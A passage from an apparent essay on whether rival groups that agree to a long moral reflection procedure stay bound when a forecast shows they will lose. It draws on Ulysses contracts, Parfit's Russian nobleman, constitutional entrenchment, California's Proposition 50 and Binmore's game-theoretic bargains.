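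Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced that an international research team had concluded that the benefits of Ulysses contracts clearly outweigh the risks. The team relied on interviews and a review of the arguments, which can show what people value about directives but not how much difference the binding makes. A French randomised trial led by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) doesn't settle this either, because it tested ordinary advance directives, in which patients wrote down a crisis plan and their wishes with a trained peer. It did not test whether overruling a patient's later refusal helps.

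The patients' support for binding also depends on experience that C lacks. Someone who has been through several episodes can compare what she wanted during each one with what she thought of it after recovering. C will probably go through the procedure only once. It has never read such a forecast before, and it can't expect to unlearn the forecast the way a patient recovers from an episode.

### The Russian nobleman

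Derek Parfit described a case without illness or temptation in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

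In middle age he no longer believes in socialism. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Is she free to do as he asks?

Parfit thinks most people would say that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them, however the promise was worded. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes may refuse when you beg for one, because addiction clouds your judgement, as the Sirens cloud Odysseus's. The middle-aged Russian's judgement is sound, but he has come to want something else.

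His wife can still refuse if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else. On Parfit's view, a person's survival over time consists in psychological links such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and these links can be weaker or stronger. After a great change, we can sensibly speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that the young man she married is gone, and that the older one cannot release her on his behalf. Her promise is then like a promise to a parent, now dead, to look after his children, because nobody can release her from it.

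This case is closer to C's than the sailor's or the patient's is, because a long moral inquiry can also change people's values permanently without making them ill or irrational. It also raises the question of which values should count. In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man "only as his later self". Parfit changed this to "his corrupted later self" in 1984. The young man is sure that any change in his ideals would be for the worse. Parties to a reflection procedure can't assume this about themselves, since they agreed to the procedure partly to find out whether their present values are mistaken.

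C also has a different reason for binding itself. The Russian wants to make sure he later acts on his present ideals, while C promised to act on the procedure's conclusion even if it went against C's ideals. When C asks to leave after a bad forecast, it may be acting out of loyalty to the values it had when it signed. The wife's argument for loyalty to an earlier self could therefore support letting C go.

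### Can one self bind another?

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that Parfit's reasoning undermines the young man's plan. Beck accepts for the sake of argument that people can bind only themselves by a promise, and that only the person who received the promise can release them from it. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away land that the older man was going to inherit. Parfit uses the rule about release to hold the wife to her promise, but ignores the rule about binding only oneself.

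The wife will also have changed. Beck supposes that about twenty years pass between her promise and her husband's request, which by Parfit's own account is long enough for psychological links to weaken a lot. If she has become a different self, the promise may no longer bind her. But if she is still close enough to her earlier self to be bound, her husband may also be close enough to his to release her. Beck adds that if the change in the husband counts as a death, she is a widow and can't consent to anything as a wife. He concludes that nobody who thought about selves in this way could sincerely make a long-term promise.

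Parfit anticipated part of this problem. He noticed that a promise to help "you and all your later selves" protects the recipient, however much they change. A promise by "I and all my later selves" is less secure, because one could object that people can commit only their present selves. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that a commitment weakens as the person who made it changes.

If a procedure takes centuries, the signers' descendants will have to keep the promise, so the objection doesn't depend on a theory of successive selves. If C's founders sign away resources that their great-grandchildren would have controlled, those descendants can complain that nobody asked them. Parfit makes a similar point about a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend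 themselves.

But if this objection always succeeded, no state could make a lasting treaty. Most people accept that a country remains bound when its government changes, especially if it has kept the benefits of the deal. C's descendants may have inherited such benefits, such as peace with A and B. They have a stronger complaint if the founders enjoyed all the benefits and left them only the obligations.

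### A better-informed party with rivals on board

The four cases differ in what changes the later self and in who holds it to the plan.

| | What changes | Is the change temporary? | Who enforces the plan? | Do the enforcers gain at the later self's expense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | A song overpowers his judgement | Yes | His crew | No |
| Patient | Illness distorts her thinking | Usually | Doctors and a judge | No |
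| Nobleman | His ideals fade | No | His wife | No |
| Group C | It learns that it will probably lose | No | Groups A and B | Yes |

C knows more after the forecast than it did when it signed, if the forecast is any good. Its earlier self was ignorant on purpose, which made its choice more impartial but did not make it a better judge of C's interests. So A and B can't justify holding C to the agreement the way a doctor would, by telling C that they are protecting it from a confused state of mind.

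Part of the analogy holds. C can foresee that bad news will make it too quick to believe that the procedure is faulty, much as a patient can foresee that illness will affect her judgement. It could therefore agree in advance to let an outside judge decide whether the procedure has gone wrong. But this would bind C only on that question. If the procedure hasn't gone wrong, C may still prefer to leave simply because it is losing.

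C's situation also differs because it bound itself together with its rivals. *Ulysses' will* describes self-control by means of outside constraints as a game in which the players are the same self at different times. Ulysses would want the rope even if he were the only passenger. C accepted a restriction on itself only as the price of restricting A and B. (Elster came to have doubts about calling constitutions self-binding, which the next section discusses.)

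In the earlier two-group example, keeping the loser in the agreement leaves it 0.1 worse off and the winner 0.5 better off than if the loser left. A doctor who cared only about the loser would let it leave. The reason to hold it to the agreement is that the winner took the same risk and would have had to accept the same loss if it had lost.

### A promise that others can refuse to waive

This makes C's obligation easier to explain than the wife's. The Russian's wife made her promise to her husband, so it is natural to think that he can release her. C made its promise to A and B, who are still there, are of sound mind, and don't want to release it. C therefore can't release itself, whether or not it is the same self as before.

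Suppose the young man in Parfit's story had promised the land to the peasants themselves, and they had turned down farms elsewhere because they relied on him. When his ideals faded, he would need the peasants to release him, and his wife's consent would not be enough. They could justify refusing without any theory about earlier selves, because they had given something up in return for his word.

A and B can also agree to release C from the agreement, perhaps in exchange for compensation. Even if the original agreement forbade renegotiation, all three could later drop that rule, just as the general can replace his first order. If A has changed a great deal, C might wonder whether the present A can waive a promise made to the earlier one. The parties can avoid this problem by making their promises to one another "and all successors", which follows Parfit's wording for later selves.

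The parties' power to waive promises is more worrying when the procedure affects beings who are not parties to it. Suppose the outcome of the deliberation is that animals or digital minds deserve a large share of the future's resources. A, B and C might all prefer to keep those resources and release one another from the agreement. The peasants in Parfit's original story were in a similar position because nobody had promised them anything and their hopes depended on the wife. The parties could appoint a trustee with the right to refuse release on behalf of such beings, though the trustee would need some way to enforce a refusal.

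A and B also need a way to hold C to the agreement. If they refuse to release C, it will wrong them by leaving, which gives it a reason to stay if it cares about keeping its word. But C's promise alone does not prevent it from leaving, whereas Ulysses was tied with a rope, Dutch doctors can go to a judge, and the young Russian relied on courts that would enforce his document.

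## Do constitutions hold against those they turn out to harm?

Groups A and B could try to hold C to its promise by writing the agreement into a constitution and entrenching it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, or formally impossible to change. Countries have entrenched rules for more than two centuries, often rules that later hurt somebody powerful enough to attack them.

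### How to make a rule hard to change

Most constitutions require a supermajority to amend them. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block it. Sweden's parliament must pass an amendment twice with a general election in between, which gives voters time to object and leaves the proposers unsure who will hold power at the second vote. Courts protect entrenched rules by striking down ordinary laws that conflict with them.

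Germany also forbids some constitutional amendments. Two thirds of the Bundestag and two thirds of the Bundesrat, which represents the states, can change most of the Basic Law, the country's constitution. But Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the country's division into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

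Someone still has to interpret even a clause like this. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court considered an amendment that replaced court review of some secret surveillance with review by a body that parliament appointed. The court decided that Article 79(3) allowed the change, but three judges dissented. The Basic Law also provides for its own replacement, since under Article 146 it lapses on the day a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

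How strict should an entrenched rule be? Aidt and Giovannoni (2004), in *Constitutional Rules*, work this out for people choosing behind a veil of ignorance. In their model, a reform gives each winner a gain of *w* and costs each loser either *y* or a larger amount *z*. Keeping things as they are gives everyone 0. If a share *p* of the population wins and losers lose *y*, the average gain is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*y*, which is positive when

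*p* > *y* / (*w* + *y*).

Suppose each winner gains 1 (*w*), and each loser loses 1 from a mild reform (*y*) or 4 from a severe one (*z*). A simple majority is then the right rule for mild reforms, while severe ones should need 80% support. If the constitution has to apply one threshold to both kinds, and they are equally common, losers lose 2.5 on average and the best threshold is 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. This blocks a mild reform that 60% would gain from, and lets through a severe one that 75% support, even though it does more harm than good.

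Aidt and Giovannoni look for ways to make a threatened minority reveal how much it stands to lose. One is to give people a few free vetoes to use across many decisions, so that they save them for the worst cases. But if a reflection procedure delivers only one verdict, C has no reason to save its veto and would use it against any result it disliked. Another solution is to set stricter thresholds for listed subjects, as a bill of rights does. This could protect C, provided the parties can say in advance which subjects are dangerous.

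Aidt and Giovannoni cite a count in which more than 96% of constitutions had an amendment procedure. In their model, an amendment rule helps people respond to a threat that nobody could specify at the start, but the people who decide on the amendment know their own interests by then. The model implies that the rule is worth having only if the threat is likely enough. For less likely threats, something like a procedure for declaring an emergency works better.

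### Should one generation bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson thought the earth belongs to the living. In 1789 he calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years, and he proposed that every constitution should expire after that time.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes answered this kind of objection in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that binding rules make democracy possible, much as rules of grammar make speech possible. A people can't decide anything together until it has settled who may vote and how to count the votes, and if every generation had to settle this again, each would have less time for everything else. Some entrenched rules also protect later majorities' ability to change their minds, for example by guaranteeing that the opposition can speak.

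In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the comparison with Ulysses. He imagined a woman named Bridget who has wavered between religious views. She settles on a fundamentalist faith, locks up her library and gives a friend the keys, with instructions never to return them. A few months later she has doubts and asks for the keys. Bridget isn't drunk or ill, and a friend who refuses her is taking one side in an argument she is still having with herself.

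Waldron thinks citizens who disagree about rights are in Bridget's position. Entrenchment settles their dispute in favour of whoever won it first. A constitution also doesn't work like a rope, because judges have to apply it. Judges also disagree about rights and settle the matter by majority vote, with far fewer people voting.

Holmes's argument works best for rules that keep an inquiry going, and Waldron's for rules that lock in its answer. A reflection procedure needs both kinds of rule. If the parties entrench every group's right to present evidence, A, B and C can debate without first having to settle the rules of debate. But the parties also promise to carry out the verdict, and if that can't be undone, anyone who later disagrees will have no say. Waldron's objection therefore applies mainly to carrying out the verdict, which is also the step where C has most reason to leave.

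The political scientist Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, uses Buchanan's theory to defend constitutional limits on majorities. He argues that such limits are democratic if citizens would agree to them unanimously when choosing the system they will live under. He expects such agreement when people are uncertain how the rules will affect them, but concedes that it may be impossible when groups already have strong beliefs about which rules favour them. His argument gives the signers a good reason to accept the limits, but a weaker one to people who never signed or who have learned something the signers did not know.

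Elster, who had made Ulysses a standard example of self-binding, later doubted that the example fits constitutions. In *Ulysses unbound* he repeated a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people try to bind others and never themselves. A majority that expects to lose power has good reason to entrench its favourite policies against its successors. A whole society that wants to bind itself has nobody outside it to enforce the constraint.

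For A, B and C, the purpose of the agreement is to bind others, and the deal is fair as long as each group takes the same risk. But if A has secretly seen a forecast in its own favour when the parties sign, it takes no risk, and entrenchment only makes its advantage harder to undo. A private forecast is therefore worth more before signing when the agreement is harder to change.

### A law with nobody above it

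If a tenant refuses to pay rent, the landlord can go to court, and the state will force the tenant to pay or leave. A constitution lacks this backing because it is supposed to control the state itself. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) quotes Holmes's version of the puzzle: "why do people with guns obey people without guns?"

Lawyers have long doubted whether international law can bind powerful countries. No world government can make them comply, so sceptics say they obey only when it suits them. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that the same doubt applies to constitutional law, which also has no enforcer able to compel powerful politicians to accept unpopular decisions. They call both "public law", meaning law that creates states and also tries to restrain them. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had already denied that either was properly called law.

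Comparing constitutions with treaties can make constitutions look weaker or treaties look stronger. Goldsmith and Levinson are more interested in explaining the difficulty the two share than in choosing between these readings. Governments often obey courts that could not force them to, but calling an agreement a constitution doesn't give anyone new power to enforce it. Scholars still disagree about whether the Articles of Confederation, which joined the American states before 1789, were a constitution or a treaty.

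The difficulty therefore depends on who the parties are. If A, B and C are churches or campaign groups inside one country, the state can enforce their agreement as it enforces other contracts. If they are themselves states, or one of them controls the government, the agreement can't be enforced this way. Entrenchment makes it harder for C to renegotiate lawfully, but it does not physically stop C from leaving.

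### Are procedures easier to enforce than values?

A constitution's procedural rules govern how a government decides, for example by requiring both chambers to vote on every tax. Its substantive rules govern what the government may decide, for example by requiring taxes to be fair. *Substance vs. procedure* (Vanberg, 2011) argues that once designers take enforcement into account, procedural rules have significant advantages over rules that try to secure broader values.

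If nobody stands above the government, it will face consequences for a breach only if enough people recognise the breach and act together. This suggests that procedural rules are easier to enforce than standards of fairness. Suppose three groups must each recognise a breach independently before any of them will resist. If each has a 95% chance of noticing that a chamber never voted on a tax, all three will notice about 86% of the time. But if each has only a 60% chance of judging a tax unfair, all three will do so about 22% of the time.

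Procedures can also let someone with a stake in a decision block it. A second chamber that dislikes a tax can vote against it without asking a court to decide what fairness requires.

Both reasons apply to part of a reflection procedure. If the agreement calls for a panel of 500 people drawn by lot, A and B will notice if C's friends fill the seats instead. But they may argue for years about whether the panel gave every moral view a fair hearing.

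But C can see everyone follow every procedural rule and still lose everything it cares about. A guaranteed minimum would give C a reason to stay, but that is a substantive rule. If the parties set the minimum at, say, a tenth of all resources, it is almost as easy to check as a lottery, so the advantage may lie in clear rules more than in procedural ones. A and B also need some way to stop C from walking out, which is a bigger problem than detection because everyone will know if C leaves.

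*Magna Carta Revisited*, an article on whether procedural rules protect a constitution better than substantive ones, looks at chapter 61 of Magna Carta, an early attempt to write enforcement into a charter. The chapter set up a council of 25 barons who could seize King John's castles and lands if he broke his promises. John accepted it in June 1215, but about ten weeks later the Pope annulled the charter at John's request, and civil war followed. The reissue of 1216 dropped the council, but later versions kept some of the charter's substantive promises, including protection from imprisonment without lawful judgment. This is only one case, but the enforcement procedure failed before some of the substantive promises did, even though it was backed by armed men.

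### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that half last no more than about 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure, and that only about one in five lasts 50 years. The American constitution is an extreme exception, and proposals for a reflection lasting centuries would need more exceptions like it.

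These figures don't measure how often losers break agreements. A country may replace its constitution because nearly everyone wants a better one, or because it has lost a war. But the study is relevant to designing agreements, because it found that constitutions tended to last longer when more groups were part of the bargain and when the text was more detailed and easier to amend. If people can't change a rule, they may get rid of the whole constitution, so entrenching a rule very strictly can shorten its life.

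A government can also ignore a constitution that formally remains in force. Jerg Gutmann, Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska and Stefan Voigt built a database that compares the promises in constitutions with what governments do, in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Compliance rose over the period, mostly around 1990. Democracies complied more than other governments, and military dictatorships complied least.

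Governments also complied more where the constitution allowed a leader who violated it to be dismissed. This fits the idea that enforcement works better when somebody has the power to act on a breach, though countries whose leaders already respect the rules may be more willing to adopt such a clause. Involving rival parties in the drafting also seems to help compliance, more than mass public participation does. It is less clear that it helps when drafters don't know how the rules will affect them, since *Veilonomics* (Voigt 2015) concludes that experiments and data have refuted the main claims for constitutional veils.

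### California suspends a neutral map

In much of the United States, state legislatures draw the boundaries of congressional districts. A majority party can gerrymander, or draw them to win as many seats as possible. In 2008, Californians voted to have an independent citizens' commission draw the state's legislative districts, and in 2010 they voted to have it draw congressional districts too. The state's Democratic leaders had never liked the idea, according to Walters's column *Gerrymander Worked; Will It Again?* (2026).

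By 2025, California had used its redistricting commission's latest map in two elections, so the results were known. Democrats held 43 of the state's 52 House seats and could expect more if they drew the districts themselves, but they had left the commission in place for about fifteen years.

Then President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their map between censuses, which states rarely do. Forecasters expected the new map to gain them up to five seats. With 219 Republicans and 213 Democrats in the national House, five seats could decide who controlled it. Miller and Lathan report in *Democrats’ blue wave beat Texas’ GOP gerrymanders* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote to the governor of Texas and offered to stop California's redistricting if Texas stopped its own. Texas went ahead, and California's legislature responded by adopting a map that might gain Democrats five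 seats.

Entrenchment made a difference here. The legislatures of Texas, Missouri and North Carolina could enact their new maps themselves, but California's voters had given the commission the power to draw the maps, so voters had to approve taking it away (Texas Public Radio, *California voters OK new congressional lines, boosting Democrats ahead of midterms*, 2025). Proposition 50 asked them to use the legislature's map in 2026, 2028 and 2030 and then return the work to the commission.

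Supporters presented the measure as self-defence. Former President Barack Obama said in an advertisement that Republicans wanted to steal enough seats to rig the next election, and that Californians could stop them. Opponents replied that two wrongs don't make a right. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the former Republican governor who had championed the commission, said it made no sense to fight Trump by becoming him, according to the Associated Press' *California voters approve new US House map to boost Democrats in 2026* (2025).

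The measure passed on 4 November 2025 by 7,452,222 votes to 4,116,452 (64.4% to 35.6%), according to the near-final count in Lake County News' *Elections office certifies final election results*. Supporters had raised nearly $120 million and opponents $44 million. Texas Public Radio reports that polls in the last week of the campaign showed more than 90% of Democrats in favour and more than 90% of Republicans against, yet the commission remained popular. Many Democrats seem to have approved of neutral maps but still voted to suspend one when they could see how keeping it would hurt their party.

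California needed only a simple majority of voters to approve the change. If it had required two thirds, the same ballots would have left Proposition 50 about 260,000 votes short. The Swedish method would have delayed the second vote until after the 2026 election. Either rule would have protected the commission, but Texas would still have had its new map, because California's voters could bind only their own legislature.

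### What happened in 2026

The two maps performed very differently in the November 2026 election.

| | Seats the new map targeted | Targeted seats won | Party's seats before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in California | 5 | 5 | 43, then 48 |
| Republicans in Texas | 5 | 1 | 25, then 24 |

The Texas totals come from CBS News' *Challenges may lie ahead for Republicans after redistricting in Texas backfires*. Republican planners had relied on how people voted in 2024. Associated Press estimates in Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* show that Trump would have won more than 54% of that year's vote in all but one of the target districts in states where Republicans redrew maps to gain seats. Public opinion then turned against him. The law professor Justin Levitt told the Associated Press that some of the people drawing the lines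 had probably become cocky.

The forecast was wrong about the number of seats but probably right about which party the maps would help. Democrats won at least 257 House seats on a national swing that would have hurt Republicans under any map. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) compared the results with what the 2024 maps would probably have produced. He concluded that the new maps gave Republicans several more seats than they would otherwise have won, with gains in Texas and Florida and possible losses in North Carolina.

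Without the five California seats that Proposition 50 targeted, the Democrats would still have had 252, well above the 218 they needed for a House majority. The Republican consultant Rob Stutzman thinks they would have done well in California without the measure. In the Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026), Paul Mitchell, who drew the new map, disputes that they would have won all five seats without it and says it would have been foolish to sit back and trust the future. Nobody knew in 2025 how large the swing would be, so supporters can defend the measure as insurance that turned out to be unnecessary.

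A forecast can therefore break a neutral rule even if it is wrong. California had to decide before the election that would test the prediction about Texas, and by the time the prediction proved wrong, the commission's map had already been replaced. Parties to a reflection procedure would face the same problem if they had to prepare their fallbacks before they could check a forecast.

The retaliation also harmed people who had no part in what happened in Texas. Registered Republicans make up 25% of California's electorate, but the party now holds four of the state's 52 seats, or less than 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Millions of Californians have been cast adrift. For nothing* (2026). One new district joined rural conservatives in the far north to wealthy, liberal Marin County, near San Francisco. Taking fair districts from Republicans in California did not restore those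 that Democrats had lost in Texas. Similarly, if C's leaders answer a breach by A with a breach of their own, they may harm members of A who had argued for keeping the agreement.

### How far the case carries over

The commission was neutral between parties within California, but the Democrats judged it by its effect on the balance in Congress. When both parties could gerrymander nationally and only one did, a neutral map in the largest state gave that party an advantage. Group C would be in the Democrats' position if it kept its promise to A and B while a fourth group, outside the agreement, seized resources that C might have claimed. A reflection procedure that leaves out powerful groups would face this kind of pressure even if everyone inside it were satisfied.

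The case is less informative about whether parties keep agreements they made in ignorance. California's Democratic leaders never agreed to the commission. Voters imposed it on them, and fifteen years later a different electorate suspended it. It was also known before the forecast that Democrats lost seats under the commission's map. The threat from Texas was new, and it made those seats far more valuable.

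The party that reopened the rules was also the stronger one. Democrats had a large majority in the state, so they could use the amendment procedure as written. Clear procedural rules help people recognise a breach, but no breach occurred here. A minority in C's position couldn't have won such a vote, and would have had to renegotiate or leave.

Other states show that formal protections sometimes hold. Boston 25 News reports that courts blocked the Republican map in Missouri and that voters then rejected it. *Republican gerrymandering worked pretty well in Texas and Florida* (Hunt, 2026) reports that a Democratic attempt to redraw Virginia's map failed. But courts can also remove protections, as the Supreme Court did in April 2026 when it weakened the Voting Rights Act, which had protected many districts with black majorities. Several southern states then redrew their maps.

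California's commission is due to return after the 2030 census. Walters expects the state to lose three to five seats because its population has stopped growing, and thinks a fair map would probably end the careers of more than five Democrats. Party leaders could ask voters to abolish the commission in 2028 or 2030. By then, the people elected under the temporary map will have a good idea of who would lose their seats if the commission returned.

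## Which agreements last when nobody enforces them?

California had courts and election officials to carry out what its voters decided. Rival groups with no government above them need a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party prefers to keep at every stage. This limits the terms they can usefully choose, and they have to consider that limit before they know the outcome.

### The largest total or equal gains?

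Behind a veil of ignorance, Harsanyi's chooser maximises average welfare and Rawls's protects the worst position. In his lecture *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Binmore (2007) argues that the bargain people reach behind the veil depends on enforcement. If an outside body will enforce it, they reach a utilitarian bargain, which maximises total welfare. If nobody will, they reach an egalitarian one, in which everyone gains equally. Binmore proves this in his book *Natural Justice* (2005), but a small example shows the reasoning.

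Two people must choose one of three arrangements. One will be Adam and the other Eve, and each is equally likely to get either role. The invented numbers show how much each role gains over the present situation, on a common scale.

| Arrangement | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Mild | 70 | 45 | 57.5 |
| Level | 55 | 55 | 55 |

With an enforcer, both people prefer the steep arrangement because it has the highest average. Suppose that without one, whoever turns out to be Eve can insist that they go back behind the veil and draw roles again. Under the steep arrangement she gains only 30, while a new draw gives her an even chance of 90 or 30, worth 60 on average, so she insists. Under the mild arrangement she gains 45 and a new draw is worth 57.5, so she insists then too. The level arrangement is the only one under which nobody wants another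 draw.

In general, let Adam's gain be *g<sub>A</sub>* and Eve's be *g<sub>E</sub>*. Adam is content if *g<sub>A</sub>* is at least (*g<sub>A</sub>* + *g<sub>E</sub>*)/2, which means he gains at least as much as Eve. Eve is content only if she gains at least as much as Adam. Both conditions hold only when the gains are equal, so they choose the largest equal gain available. This is the outcome Rawls wanted, but reaching it doesn't require them to be as pessimistic as his maximin rule does. In this example, they gain 5 points less on average than they would with an enforcer.

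The son in Machina's story wanted a second coin toss for the same reason as Eve. His mother could refuse him, but Binmore's people have no one with that power.

Harsanyi and Rawls avoided the problem by assuming people would honour the bargain out of what Harsanyi called "moral commitment" and Rawls "natural duty". Binmore thinks they were not entitled to invent these. Binmore (1988) had already pointed out in *Social Contract II* that announcing a commitment is not enough, because some mechanism has to make it binding. Appointing officials to enforce it doesn't help if their own interests are ignored. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, applies the same standard to the procedure for finding a fair outcome. He assumes people will cheat on it whenever they can, so a procedure can work only if it gives nobody a reason to cheat. He thinks Rawls could have reached his egalitarian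 conclusion this way, by taking his worry about the strains of commitment to its logical conclusion.

### Equal gains can still favour the strong

Binmore's egalitarian bargain equalises gains over the status quo, not final positions. If three groups start with 50, 30 and 10 units and share 60 more, equal gains leave them with 70, 50 and 30, so the strongest group stays the strongest.

The gains are also equal only after each person's gain has been divided by a "social index", a number that expresses how the society compares one person's gains with another's. If *x* is what a person ends up with, *s* what they started with and *w* their index, the bargain requires

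(*x<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>A</sub>*) / *w<sub>A</sub>* = (*x<sub>E</sub>* − *s<sub>E</sub>*) / *w<sub>E</sub>*.

Suppose Adam's index is 2, Eve's is 1, and they have 30 units to divide. If each person's gain is their units divided by their index, the gains are equal when Adam gets 20 and Eve gets 10. A utilitarian who uses the same indices maximises the sum of these corrected gains. Each unit then counts for 1/2 if Adam gets it and 1 if Eve does, so all 30 go to Eve. The same indices therefore favour either Adam or Eve, depending on whether anyone enforces the bargain.

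Binmore expects these indices to change over time until the fair outcome coincides with the one that Adam and Eve would reach by hard bargaining. He treats fairness as a way to choose among the many possible balances of power, not as a substitute for power. His egalitarian result therefore protects a weak group less than the word "egalitarian" suggests. It stops the others from offering terms that the group will want to reopen, but it doesn't make up for the group's weakness.

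As evidence, Binmore cites psychological experiments in which people divide a surplus in proportion to what each person is thought to deserve. The results fit his formula, but they don't show that people arrive at it by imagining themselves behind a veil.

### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden made a similar criticism in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture. He agrees that moral rules evolve and have no higher authority. But he doubts that evolution has produced anything as elaborate as a bargain between ideally rational people who don't know who they are.

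One of Binmore's examples is drivers working out who gives way in heavy traffic. Sugden imagines two cars reaching a crossroads from opposite directions, one going straight on and the other turning across its path. On Binmore's theory, each driver imagines being behind a veil of ignorance, compares the two drivers' interests and works out what they would have agreed. But in Sugden's experience, whoever arrives first goes first. Because drivers expect others to follow this rule, they follow it themselves and think anyone who breaks it is unfair. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works at many kinds of junction, whether or not anybody would have chosen it behind the veil.

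Binmore agreed that social norms usually develop gradually, but replied that fairness norms are special and that Rawls and Harsanyi had noticed something real about them. He accepted that his method, which moves between rational choice and evolution, is speculative.

Sugden's criticism seriously weakens Binmore's account of where fairness comes from. It does less to weaken the conditional argument about Adam and Eve, which still holds for people who explicitly agree in ignorance and can insist on a new draw. The crossroads example also suggests a difficulty for reflection procedures. Drivers keep to their rule because they have seen others keep to it thousands of times, but nobody has any such experience of groups accepting a moral verdict that went against them.

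Another difference makes equality less necessary for groups A, B and C than for Adam and Eve. Adam and Eve only pretend not to know who they are, so they can pretend again as often as they like. The groups really didn't know who would win. Once they have a good forecast, repeating the same procedure will probably give the same result, so asking for a repeat doesn't give C a fresh chance. C's real alternative is to leave and take its fallback, so the agreement only has to give C more than that fallback, which is usually much less than an equal share.

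### Taking turns at being lucky

Binmore thinks human fairness began with sharing food, which vampire bats also do. A bat that fails to find blood for several nights in a row dies. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry neighbour, even an unrelated one, and is more likely to help a neighbour that has fed it before. Sharing lasts without an outside enforcer because a bat that has fed tonight will be hungry on some later night and may need the same help.

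Game theorists model agreements that nobody enforces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Binmore's version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who meets the other only once does best to defect. But suppose they play indefinitely, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other ever defects. A player who defects then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Players multiply a payoff by a discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, for each round they have to wait for it. The later losses therefore add up to *δ* + *δ*<sup>2</sup> + *δ*<sup>3</sup> + …, which equals *δ*/(1 − *δ*). This is at least 1 when *δ* is at least 0.5, so neither player then gains by defecting.

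The "folk theorem" generalises this. Players who meet indefinitely can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit them to, as long as they are patient enough and can see what the others do. Cooperation can therefore last, but so can many other outcomes, and the theorem doesn't help the players choose among them. Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way to make that choice.

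An insurance agreement that nobody enforces lasts only if, in every round, what each party would gain by leaving today is no more than the discounted value of what it would lose later. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) applies this condition to firms that protect workers from changes in wages, when either side can leave if the market offers better terms. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) applies it to people who share fluctuating incomes but cannot commit to keep doing so.

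Forethought's insurance example can be turned into a repeated agreement of this kind. In every round, chance decides which party receives 100 units and which 25. Resources are again worth their square root, so an equal split of 62.5 is worth 7.91 to each. If the party that has just received 100 leaves, it keeps the whole amount, worth 10, and gains 2.09. From then on it is on its own, and its average falls from 7.91 to 7.5, a loss of 0.41 in each later round. It stays if

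2.09 ≤ 0.41 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which requires a *δ* of at least about 0.84.

Less patient parties can still share something. The table shows the most even division that the luckier party will accept rather than leave.

| Discount factor | Luckier party keeps | Other party gets | Average value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 or more | 62.5 | 62.5 | 7.91 |
| 0.80 | 71.6 | 53.4 | 7.88 |
| 0.75 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 7.79 |
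| 0.67 or less | 100 | 25 | 7.50 |

At a discount factor of 0.80, the parties keep nearly all the benefit of insurance, although the luckier one keeps considerably more than half. If the winner has to give up slightly less, an agreement can therefore be much less likely to break and still be nearly as good.

The discount factor must also include the chance that the relationship will end. A party that values each later round at 0.9 of the one before, and sees a 10% chance after each round that there won't be another, effectively has a discount factor of 0.81. The equal split fails for that party even though it is fairly patient.

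### Forgiveness and forecasts

These calculations assume that a party that leaves is never readmitted. According to Binmore, diamond dealers in Antwerp come close to this. They hand stones to one another for inspection without written contracts, and they exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. But he observes that people seldom punish members of their own circle so harshly, since the next offender may be a friend, a relative or themselves. Both parties to the insurance agreement would also gain by starting again after a breach. If they were known to forgive after five rounds, a party that left would gain 2.09 and lose at most about 2.03 (five rounds at about 0.41 each), so the equal split would break down however patient the parties were.

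A forecast causes similar damage, because the agreement holds only as long as whoever is winning now expects to need the others' help later. Suppose the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, so that the equal split normally holds. One party then learns privately that it will receive 100 units in the next round as well as in this one. By leaving now, it gains about 3.98 over these two rounds and loses about 3.29 over the later ones, so it leaves. A party that knows it will receive the 100 units for *n* rounds, counting the present one, stays only if *δ<sup>n</sup>* is at least 0.84. This requires a discount factor of at least about 0.92 for two rounds and about 0.98 for ten. If the party learns that it will always receive the 100 units, no discount factor is high enough to make it stay.

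### A verdict carried out once

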